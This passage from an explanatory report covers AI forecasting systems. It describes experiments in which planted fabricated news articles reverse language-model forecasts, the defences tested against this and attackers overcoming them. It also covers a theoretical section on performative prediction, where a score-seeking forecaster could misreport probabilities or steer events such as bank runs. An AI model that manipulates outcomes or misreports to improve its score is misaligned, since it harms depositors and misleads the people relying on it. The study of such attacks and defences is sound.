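Zhang and Stadie tested models from five companies on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases, drawn from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. For each question, Zhang and Stadie collected genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date and had a language model write one false article. Each false article resembled a news-wire report of an invented event and contained no forecast and no instructions to the forecaster.

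Zhang and Stadie first placed the article directly in the model's context, ahead of four genuine passages. Their main measure was the reversal rate, the share of forecasts against the article that switched to its side. It was 82% on stock questions, pooled across three of the models, and 74% on the other questions, pooled across four. Individual models ranged from 75% to 97% on stocks. When the researchers repeated the run without the article, only 17% of comparable stock forecasts changed direction.

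As a control, Zhang and Stadie put an extra genuine article in the same position. It changed 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for the fabricated article. On the other questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the effect comes from the invented claim, not simply from adding a document. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that models give more weight to false reports than to equally important true ones. Someone who makes up news can choose an event large enough to change a forecast. One of the false articles announced a $2.5 billion government fine against Disney, and few genuine articles in a typical fortnight contain news that dramatic. If the fine had been real, the model would have been right to lower its forecast.

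In the second test, the researchers added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. They rebuilt two leading forecasters from published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI laboratory, has ten agents that search separately and a supervisor model that reviews their forecasts. The system that xAI entered in ForecastBench averages eight separate runs of Grok. On stock questions, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster found the article in 88% of runs and the rebuilt xAI system in 90%, compared with 17% for a simple forecaster that searched once.

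| Questions | Simple forecaster: found / reversed | AIA Forecaster: found / reversed | Grok system: found / reversed | Reversed without the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% | about 20% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% | about 5% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% | about 5% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% | about 5% |

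The last column is important, especially for stocks. The simple forecaster reversed 76% of opposing stock forecasts when it found the article and 20% when it didn't. With a 17% chance of finding it, the expected reversal rate is 0.17 × 76% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 30%, and more than half of those reversals would come from runs that didn't find the article. Zhang and Stadie measured these background rates only on the simple forecaster, and systems that average many runs are probably steadier, so there is no exact baseline for the AIA Forecaster or the Grok system. Still, their reversal rates of 63% and 74% on politics are far above any plausible background rate.

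The AIA Forecaster's design gave it some protection, because each of its agents read about 22 passages and the false article was a smaller part of the evidence. When the researchers forced it into context on stock questions, the system reversed 54% of the forecasts that opposed the article, compared with 80% for simple forecasters using the same models. But the rate rose to 96% when they ran the system on Grok 4.20, so the choice of model made more difference than the number of agents.

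The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. On ForecastBench's stock questions, the article reversed 72% of the simple forecasters' opposing forecasts about the next 7 days and 54% of those about the next 30 days.

Zhang and Stadie tested rebuilt versions of the systems, because testing the vendors' live ones would have meant publishing false financial news. Stadie co-wrote the AIA Forecaster's technical report, so the rebuilt version probably follows the original design closely. But the rebuilt systems searched archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. A live search covers far more material and may rank reputable sources higher, so retrieval rates near 90% could be too high for the open web. On questions about whether a price would pass some level, the simple forecaster found the false article in only 5% of cases, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. Heavy news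 coverage seems to protect a question, so obscure questions may have little protection.

### Lu and Zhang's test with a larger archive

Lu and Zhang used a much larger archive, with 17.4 million news articles. They gave 500 resolved ForecastBench questions to three forecasters built on small open models. For each question, the forecasters could search articles from the previous 60 days. The forecasters found the planted false articles for 84% of question–article pairs, so a large archive doesn't necessarily hide a planted story.

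A single false article flipped 56% of the forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the manipulator's goal. The average forecast moved by 13 points. Running the same forecaster twice on unaltered news flipped 12%, which Lu and Zhang treat as the baseline for random variation.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of the falsehood. As a further control, Lu and Zhang added five invented but balanced articles per question, which flipped 30% of eligible forecasts from "no" to "yes". Five articles that argued for "yes" flipped 74%, so the slant accounts for about 44 percentage points of that. Lu and Zhang did not run this control with a single article.

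The forecasters were also inaccurate. With genuine news, the one that produced these flip rates had a Brier score of 0.250, the same as always answering 50% and worse than its 0.159 without any news. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.127. These small models tended to raise their probabilities when they read more articles, whether true or false. They are too inaccurate to rely on even when the news is genuine, so the result matters mainly because Zhang and Stadie found a similar weakness in far better models.

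Lu and Zhang also changed the publisher's name on otherwise identical articles. The average shift in the forecast was about 21 points whether the label was a major news agency, an obscure website or an outlet common in the archive. They conclude that the forecaster ignores where a report comes from. However, the system condensed each article into bullet points before making its forecast, and its instructions didn't ask it to keep the publisher's name, so the label may have been lost before the final step. In that case the result reflects a flaw in the pipeline, and a model given the publisher's name might still make some use of it.

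### Why false reports are hard to reject

A language model can't recall an event that happened after its training ended, so it can't check a new report against memory. Zhang and Stadie gave four models individual passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

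With so many false alarms, a flag is almost useless when fabricated passages are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 passages were fabricated, the models would flag 98 of them and about 4,550 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be fabricated.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified the fabricated one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, forecasters don't get this hint in normal use.

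The models also rarely questioned the reports while forecasting, although their instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable. The simple forecaster cited the invented event as a reason for its forecast in 95% of its explanations and expressed any doubt that the event had happened in only 6%. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor model did better, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast could replace the agents' average only when it reported high confidence, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

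A cautious forecaster would give an unconfirmed report partial weight. Suppose the right forecast is 80% if a story is true and 20% if it is false. If the story has an even chance of being true, the forecast should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. Zhang and Stadie tested something similar by giving models two false articles that pointed in opposite directions. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of their 614 explanations hedged on the direction. The share of stock forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% with no false articles to 31% with two. The models were instructed to always give a number, but they could have given one close to zero.

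### How average accuracy can hide manipulation

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 100 shares will rise or fall and is right 50 times. A manipulator then plants a story about each share, guessing its direction, and is also right 50 times. If the forecaster now follows the story 84% of the time, it is right on 42 of the 50 shares where the story was right and on 8 of the 50 where it was wrong. Its score is still 50 out of 100, but 84 of its forecasts now match the manipulator's guesses.

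Zhang and Stadie found almost exactly this pattern on their stock questions. Overall accuracy was 48% without the false articles and 52% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. When the article pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it happened to point to the right one, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

The average stayed flat only because short-term share prices are hard to predict. Suppose instead that the forecaster is right on 80 of 100 questions, every story argues against its original answer, and 74% of the forecasts reverse. It then keeps about 21 of its 80 right answers and corrects about 15 of its 20 wrong ones, leaving 36 right answers. Lu and Zhang saw similar damage to their best forecaster when they planted five articles per question arguing against its original forecasts. Its Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.372.

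A manipulator would have no reason to attack every question. If a planted story moves one forecast from 20% to 80% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error on that question rises from 0.04 to 0.64. Across 500 questions, that raises the average Brier score by only 0.0012, too little for anyone to notice. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a particular forecast is reliable when someone has a motive to influence it.

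### Defences and their costs on ordinary days

A defence against planted news can remove suspicious articles, admit only chosen publishers, or limit how much any one article can affect the final forecast. Each of these can also block genuine news or reduce its influence, so a defence's effect on forecasts when there is no attack matters as much as the protection it provides.

Zhang and Stadie's filter used the forecasting model to check each retrieved passage separately and discarded any it classified as fabricated. They also tried splitting the archive into eight parts, making one forecast from each, and taking the median, so a single article could affect only one of the eight forecasts. Lu and Zhang tested a list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive. They also tested making a separate forecast from each retrieved article and taking the median.

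| Defence | Forecasts reversed, without → with the defence | Effect on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering passages | 74% → 23% | Discarded 34% of genuine passages; changed 27% of decisions, against 18% for a plain re-run |
| Separate parts of the archive | 82% → 14% | Changed 21% of decisions, against 9% for a plain re-run |
| Publisher list (five false articles) | 74% → 14% | Brier score almost unchanged, 0.250 → 0.248 |
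| One forecast per article | 56% → 18% | Brier score improved, 0.250 → 0.222 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and Stadie and the last two from Lu and Zhang. The two studies used different models and questions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four defences. In every row, the reversal rate with the defence in place is close to the rate without an attack.

Filtering is the most disruptive of the four defences. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, it discarded 47% of fresh genuine articles, which removes much of the benefit of searching for news. With filtering, only 37% of confident forecasts remained confident and on the same side. Separate archives weakened the response to fresh genuine news by about a third. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on days without planted news, but the tests were too small to detect a loss of a few points.

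The publisher list appears not to reduce accuracy on average, but it could do so on questions that depend on local news. Small local outlets are the least likely to be on a list of frequent publishers, and they may be the only ones covering a strike at a particular port. Lu and Zhang may have missed this loss because they chose forecasting-platform questions to which ordinary news coverage would probably be relevant. They also argue that a list needs secure proof of where an article came from, such as signed news feeds or verified domains.

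In Lu and Zhang's tests, making a separate forecast from each article improved the score when no articles were planted, but perhaps only because small models lean towards "yes" when they read many articles together. A stronger model might lose accuracy if it couldn't connect facts from different articles.

Splitting an archive requires control over it, so a forecaster that searches the open web can't use this defence. Zhang and Stadie conclude that, of the defences they tested, such a forecaster can use only filtering. Lu and Zhang's method separates articles after the search, so it should also work on the open web, although nobody seems to have tested it there with a frontier model.

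In both studies, researchers acting as determined attackers overcame each of these defences. Filtering and separate archives worked better together. Against a single false article, the combination kept reversals at 11%, close to the 9% that occurred when the researchers simply reran an undefended system. A more persistent attack raised reversals to 18%, although with 42 questions, the gap between 18% and 9% could be due to chance. However, the combined system used 48 model calls per forecast, discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and changed 29% of decisions on ordinary days, compared with 9% for a plain rerun.

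Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that would take less compute, which is to give less weight to an event reported by only one source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor already detects many such events, so the rule would need no extra model calls. But true stories can also start with one source, and a forecaster that waits for a second will be late on some of them. How serious this drawback would be is still unknown. The delay would usually be a problem for a trader, but not for a charity planning next year's budget, which can easily wait a day for confirmation.

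### Real cases of planted news

False reports moved markets long before anyone used language models to forecast. On 14 May 2015, a supposed investment firm announced a takeover of the cosmetics company Avon in a filing on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database. Avon's shares rose 20%. About an hour and a half later, Avon said it had received no offer, according to Fortune (2015), which also reported that the regulator did not check the identity of people who opened filing accounts. The SEC (2015) alleged that a Bulgarian trader made about $5,000 in extra profit by selling during the rise. It also linked the group behind the filing to a false filing about another company in 2012 and a false press release in 2014. A later SEC notice describes a criminal indictment over the same conduct.

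Zhang and Stadie cite a similar hoax from September 2021, in which a fake press release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied it. In both cases, investors would have avoided the mistake by waiting for the company to confirm the news. A 2026 AI forecaster could make the same mistake and pass it on to everyone who uses its forecasts.

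State propaganda networks have tried to influence language models more directly. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. DFRLab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network almost certainly aims to shape language models' answers. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, up from 37 a year earlier. A developer can block the websites from a model's searches, but removing their material from a trained model requires expensive retraining. DFRLab did not show that any model had learned from these pages, which are a tiny share of the billions in the archive.

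Researchers disagree about how often propaganda affects chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported the false claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites, often with a warning. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that reputable media hadn't covered. The paper concludes that chatbots use poor sources when good ones are missing, which fits Zhang and Stadie's finding that genuine price reports crowded out the false article. It also criticised NewsGuard for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, though its own study used only 13 prompts.

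In a more recent test by the British think tank Demos, 16.6% of answers from five models served the propaganda of an organisation under EU and US sanctions, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported the results and OpenAI's objection that the model tested had since been retired. Many of the claims were lurid, including one that Ukraine used dead soldiers in meat products. A model can reject such a claim as implausible, but it would have much less reason to doubt a false report that a merger has been delayed. These studies also tested statements about past or present events, so their percentages don't estimate how often planted news would move a forecast.

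The closest case involving a prediction market came in August 2026, when a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published invented polls on three US races. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reported that the price of a Kalshi contract on a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts six minutes after the campaign's post. The polls on Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on prices.

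The polls' 21-year-old creator called them a social experiment and denied placing any bets. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), people with knowledge of the records said that Kalshi had found no related trades by the creator and that Polymarket had found no account. Kalshi argued that the small price change showed how well markets filter misinformation, because traders lose money when they act on it. Kalshi has an interest in saying so, and one weak hoax is a limited test, but traders do have a financial incentive to avoid being fooled, which an AI forecaster with no money at stake doesn't face in the same way. Several major poll aggregators also left the polls out because the firm had not disclosed basic information or answered questions about its methods. The models in Zhang and Stadie's experiments rarely made this kind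 of source check.

People have also tried to move prediction markets by trading rather than by planting news. Lee and colleagues mention reports of failed attempts during the 2024 US presidential election. Kalshi says a trader who put over a million dollars behind a candidate in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds.

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone planting false news to manipulate an AI forecaster, whether to profit on a prediction market or for another reason. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a forecast changes in much the same way after a false report as after a true one. Investigating a suspicious change requires knowing which articles the forecaster read and which of them changed the number. FutureSearch listed 212 sources with its answer about colds, so users can get some of this information, but few are likely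 to check a list that long before acting on the forecast.

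## Forecasts that change the probability of what they predict

An AI forecaster can mislead people even if every article it reads is true, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make failure more likely by starting a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money.

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. A model's forecast that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably have to return, the hospital may arrange extra care that makes a return less likely, so the forecast can be self-defeating.

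### Reaction functions

A reaction function, f(p), gives the probability of an event once a forecaster publishes the forecast p. If f is the same for every p, the forecast isn't performative. Forecasts are self-fulfilling where f rises with p and self-defeating where it falls. A fixed point is a forecast where p = f(p), so it is still correct after people react to it.

Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a mountain road is

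f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

Suppose drivers respond to a published forecast p of a traffic jam, so that the actual chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecast is 0%, everyone sets out and the chance is 80%. A forecaster who ignored drivers' reactions might publish 80%, but then many drivers would stay at home and the chance would fall to 32%. Publishing 32% would bring some drivers back and raise the chance to 61%. The forecast matches the actual chance only when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so 50% is the only correct forecast.

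A forecaster could find it by trial and error. If drivers face the same choice every weekend and the forecaster sets each new forecast to the probability that the last one produced, the forecasts run 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, 48% and so on, approaching 50%. Each error is 60% as large as the one before because the slope of f is −0.6. The forecasts converge only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

The correct forecast also depends on how many people believe it. If only half the drivers pay attention, the function might be 0.8 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast rises to about 62%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster therefore has to know how far people will believe a forecast to work out which forecast is correct.

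### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Now suppose that depositors ignore forecasts of a bank run below 20% and panic at forecasts above 60%. The chance of a run is 5% in the first range and 98% in the second, and it rises in a straight line between them:

f(p) = 0.05 + 2.325(p − 0.2), for p from 0.2 to 0.6.

This function has three fixed points. The expected Brier score of a correct forecast is p(1 − p).

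| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| about 31% | about 31% | 0.215 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

A forecaster rewarded for a low Brier score does best by announcing a 98% chance of a run, which causes the run. Any forecast above 60% makes the chance of a run 98%, so 98% is the best forecast in that range. The lowest possible score is 0.0475 for forecasts below 20%, and forecasts between 20% and 60% never score below 0.07.

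A forecaster can get a better expected Brier score when the outcome is more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the chance of a run in calm conditions were 1% instead of 5%, announcing 1% would give an expected score of 0.0099, and the forecaster would do best by keeping depositors calm.

A track record wouldn't reveal the problem. If one forecaster gave each of 100 such banks a 98% chance of a run, about 98 would have one, and if another gave each a 5% chance, about five would. Both forecasters would be well calibrated, and the one that caused the runs would score better.

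The 31% forecast is correct but unstable. If the forecaster starts at 35% and keeps revising to match depositors' latest reaction, the forecasts rise to 40%, 51%, 78% and then 98%. If it starts at 30%, they fall to 5%. Planted news is especially dangerous near such a threshold. If a false story raises the forecast from 5% to 65%, the chance of a run becomes 98%, and a run would make the manipulated forecast look accurate.

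This danger depends on wide reliance. Suppose only a share s of depositors follow the forecast, and the chance of a run is 0.05 + s(f(p) − 0.05). If half of them follow it, announcing 98% raises the chance of a run to only about 52%, so the forecast is wrong. If fewer than 59% follow it, 5% is the only correct forecast. A forecaster that was harmless with a few customers can therefore start a run once most depositors use it, even if its model hasn't changed.

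### Whether a correct forecast exists

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, replied that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions are continuous. This means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

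For a single probability, a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0, because no probability is negative, and at most zero when p = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

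The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it or that it is the only one. Its assumptions can also fail. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economic models, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

A decision threshold can break continuity. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. The wave then comes if the forecast is 50% or less and doesn't if it is higher, so no forecast is correct. When thousands of people or firms act at different thresholds, their combined response is fairly smooth, but an abrupt jump remains if one government acts alone or many institutions use the same forecast and threshold.

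A forecaster can get around the jump by randomising. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the event's probability, f(p), is p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 above that. No forecast is a fixed point, but a forecaster that chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

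Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react to them, without knowing in advance how they will react. The method borrows from algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. These algorithms use their past errors on similar forecasts to choose the next one, so that the errors tend to cancel. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules used during the trials. Its remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

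This largely answers Morgenstern's objection for recurring events, such as traffic jams or hospital readmissions. It is much less useful for a particular bank or treaty, where the forecaster has only one trial.

Calibration is also a weak standard. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster always predicts roughly 50% and has a Brier score of about 0.25, while a forecaster that predicts 0% makes the event almost impossible and gets a better score of 0.01. Perdomo treats this as a reason for predictors to steer outcomes deliberately. That is sensible if somebody has chosen a good outcome, such as fewer hospital readmissions, but a forecaster that steers only to improve its score may steer towards a harmful one, such as a bank run.

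### Why accuracy scores stop rewarding honesty

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards that are the same when forecasts don't influence events. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the conditions it brings about, so retraining on the resulting data would leave it unchanged. For a single probability, this means a fixed point, where the forecast equals the event's probability after people have responded to the forecast. A prediction is performatively optimal if it gets the best score when each possible prediction is scored on the outcomes it would lead to.

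The expected Brier score shows why the two come apart:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term still measures dishonesty and the second uncertainty, but the forecaster can now reduce the second by making the event more predictable. Close to a fixed point, a small lie adds almost nothing to the first term, because the square of a small number is tiny, but it can lower the second term noticeably. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

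p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The size of the lie is the slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%.

| Reaction function | Correct forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.6p (the traffic jam) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 + 0.2p | 75% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.4 − 0.4p | 29% | 33% | 27% |

The traffic forecaster stays honest only because the correct answer happens to be 50%. The second row adds numbers to Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example. There, overstating the probability of a likely event makes the event even more likely and easier to predict. In the third row, people take precautions against an unlikely danger, and the forecaster gains by exaggerating the danger so that they take more.

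*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts don't influence outcomes. For every such rule, there are reaction functions, which describe how an event's probability depends on the forecast, under which the forecaster scores better by misreporting, even when there is only one correct forecast. If reaction functions vary smoothly and at random, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never gets the best score.

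Their own bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster's best policy is to announce a run with 100% certainty, which makes the true chance 94.6%. The expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. This forecaster causes the run and also lies about its probability. In the earlier bank example, the forecaster had no reason to lie about the 98%, because the reaction function was flat there and a lie would not have changed the chance of a run.

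The formula also implies that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is small when the forecast has little effect on the event. If raising a forecast by ten points raises the event's probability by one point, the slope is 0.1 and the gap is at most 5 points. If it raises the probability by a tenth of a point, the gap is at most half a point. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random reaction functions with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the reported and true probabilities. But forecasts had a great deal of influence in these simulations, so the result doesn't show how large the errors would be for typical questions. Those errors depend on how strongly people, markets and governments respond to forecasts.

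Changing the scoring rule can only partly solve the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the slope of f has a known bound. But these rules must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. In their illustration, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. The rules also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so they could still reward forecasting the run. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed a class of rules for yes-or-no questions that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

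### Forecasts conditional on the response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could say that a large wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the question.

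That condition is reasonable when one government chooses between a few policies. It is much harder to meet if citizens also read the forecast and start avoiding crowds on their own. The method is close to useless for bank runs, because the run consists of depositors responding to the forecast by withdrawing their money.

Conditional forecasts can still give a forecaster a reason to lie. Suppose a charity will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A would succeed 50% of the time and project B 25%. An honest forecaster leads the charity to fund A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says that A has a 20% chance, the charity funds B, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast about A is never scored, because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from earlier work on decision markets and proved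 that, without further restrictions on how people respond, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest conditional forecasts.

One proposed solution is for the charity to pay the forecaster according to whether the funded project succeeds, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make recommending a worse project profitable for the forecaster. This requires someone to define success, which is easy for a project with a clear target but hard for a government weighing health against jobs.

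The other repair removes the reward for making events predictable. If several similar cases receive the same forecast, the scorer can estimate how uncertain the event was and subtract that uncertainty from the score. Suppose 20 towns each get a 30% forecast of an outbreak, and 8 of them (40%) have one. The squared gap between 40% and 30% is 0.01. The correction for chance is 0.4 × 0.6 / 19, or about 0.013, so there is no sign of a real error. Under this method, correct forecasts of 5% and 98% both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing a run. The method needs at least two comparable cases with the same forecast, so it doesn't work for unique events.

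### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete, with each scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If an action makes the outcome easier for all of them to predict, the gains in accuracy cancel out.

In the charity example, suppose the charity believes the more favourable forecast for each project. If one forecaster dishonestly says 20% for project A and its rival honestly says 50%, the charity funds A. The dishonest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for its rival, so it loses by 0.09. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker picks the best action and the forecasts about that action are honest.

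The proof assumes that the forecasters have access to the same true probabilities. Real AI forecasters have incomplete information and often make the same mistakes. If two systems both wrongly give project A a 20% chance, competition gives neither an incentive to correct the error. Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Networks trained to compete didn't, and they helped the decision-maker more, even when they disagreed about the probabilities.

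The result covers conditional forecasts, and using the same scoring for unconditional ones could backfire. Suppose two forecasters both give the bank a 5% chance of a run, and depositors react to the average forecast. If one forecaster switches to 98%, the average rises to 51.5% and the chance of a run jumps to 78%. Its forecast is then much closer to the actual probability than its rival's, so it wins by making a run more likely.

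### Reporting a set of self-consistent answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that some influence is unavoidable, because people consult forecasters in order to act on the answers. Heitzig worries instead that a forecaster with several correct answers could choose the one that suits it, and therefore proposes reporting a set of probabilities selected by a rule fixed in advance.

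The set must be self-consistent, meaning that whichever part of it a reader acts on, the resulting probability is also in the set, and that every number in the set would result from a reader acting on some part of it. Many sets can meet this condition, and the forecaster reports the smallest. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, even if f is discontinuous.

If the forecaster may report only intervals, the reported interval often runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that a forecaster would reach by starting there and revising repeatedly. In the bank example, the report is 5% to 10% if the chance of a run without a forecast is 10%, and 35% to 98% if that chance is 35%. This requires f to be continuous and never to fall as p rises. It also requires the reaction to an announced range to stay within the range of reactions to the individual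 numbers in it.

Depositors might well violate that last condition, since a report of 35% to 98% could frighten them more than any single number. The forecaster also has to estimate how people would react to ranges that nobody has published. Heitzig describes a second version that includes every fixed point, which here would give 5% to 98%. That treats the possible outcomes evenly but gives a depositor almost no information. Someone also has to judge which version to use, but they can do so openly and before anyone asks about a particular bank.

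Under a simpler rule, the forecaster would report how likely the event is if nobody reads the forecast. Heitzig objects that this probability no longer describes the actual situation once somebody reads it. In the traffic jam example, the forecast might be 80%, but the chance of a jam would be 32% once drivers had read it.

### Steering by training and steering by accident

A forecaster can steer events because its training rewarded steering, or because people react to a forecast that was only meant to be accurate. Training rewards steering if developers publish the model's forecasts, score them against outcomes the forecasts influenced, and train the model on those scores. A model trained this way on many banks could learn to predict bank runs because its predictions help cause them and therefore score well, even if no one intended this.

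In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters worry that a machine built only to make accurate predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story is the highest-rated entry in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* index.

The way AI forecasters are currently trained makes this less likely than accidental steering. Developers mostly train and test them on questions that have already resolved, so the model's answer can't change the outcome. A model that forecasts a 98% chance of a run on a bank that survived just gets a bad score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training which ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome's probability when adjusting the forecast leads towards fixed points, but doesn't favour the most predictable one. In one of Hudson's experiments, networks that had already learned to steer did so less after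 training that ignored their influence on the decision. Hudson compares this kind of training to training on historical data.

But training on past questions doesn't teach a model how people will react to its own forecasts. It learns roughly what happens when it doesn't publish one. It might publish 80% for the mountain road and be badly wrong. For a shaky bank, it might publish an honest 35%, find reports of worried depositors in its next news search, and raise its forecast step by step until the run happens. The depositors would lose their money even though nothing in the model's training had rewarded causing a run.

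Deliberate steering could still develop in other ways. Hudson notes that a model trained only on the past might learn the general aim of scoring well and pursue it by influencing events once it is in use. Competition could also select for steering. If two vendors cover different banks and one causes runs by predicting them, that vendor will have the better Brier score, and customers who compare scores will prefer it. Retraining on live questions would add a more direct incentive to steer, especially for a vendor whose forecasts are widely read.

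A vendor could measure its influence by publishing a random half of its forecasts and keeping the rest sealed until the questions resolve. If similar events happen at different rates in the two groups, publication is changing them. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference reliably could take about 1,600 questions in each group, and effects in opposite directions could cancel out unless the vendor analysed high and low forecasts separately. The comparison would not show whether the model had learned to seek that influence. That would require examining how the vendor trained the model and which outcomes improved its score.

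## Forecasts that move markets and policy

A published forecast can change an event only if people act on it. Traders may buy or sell, officials may change a policy, and journalists may report the forecast to voters and donors. There are examples of all three, but nearly all involve forecasts from markets, pollsters or public institutions, because good AI forecasters are new.

### Traders

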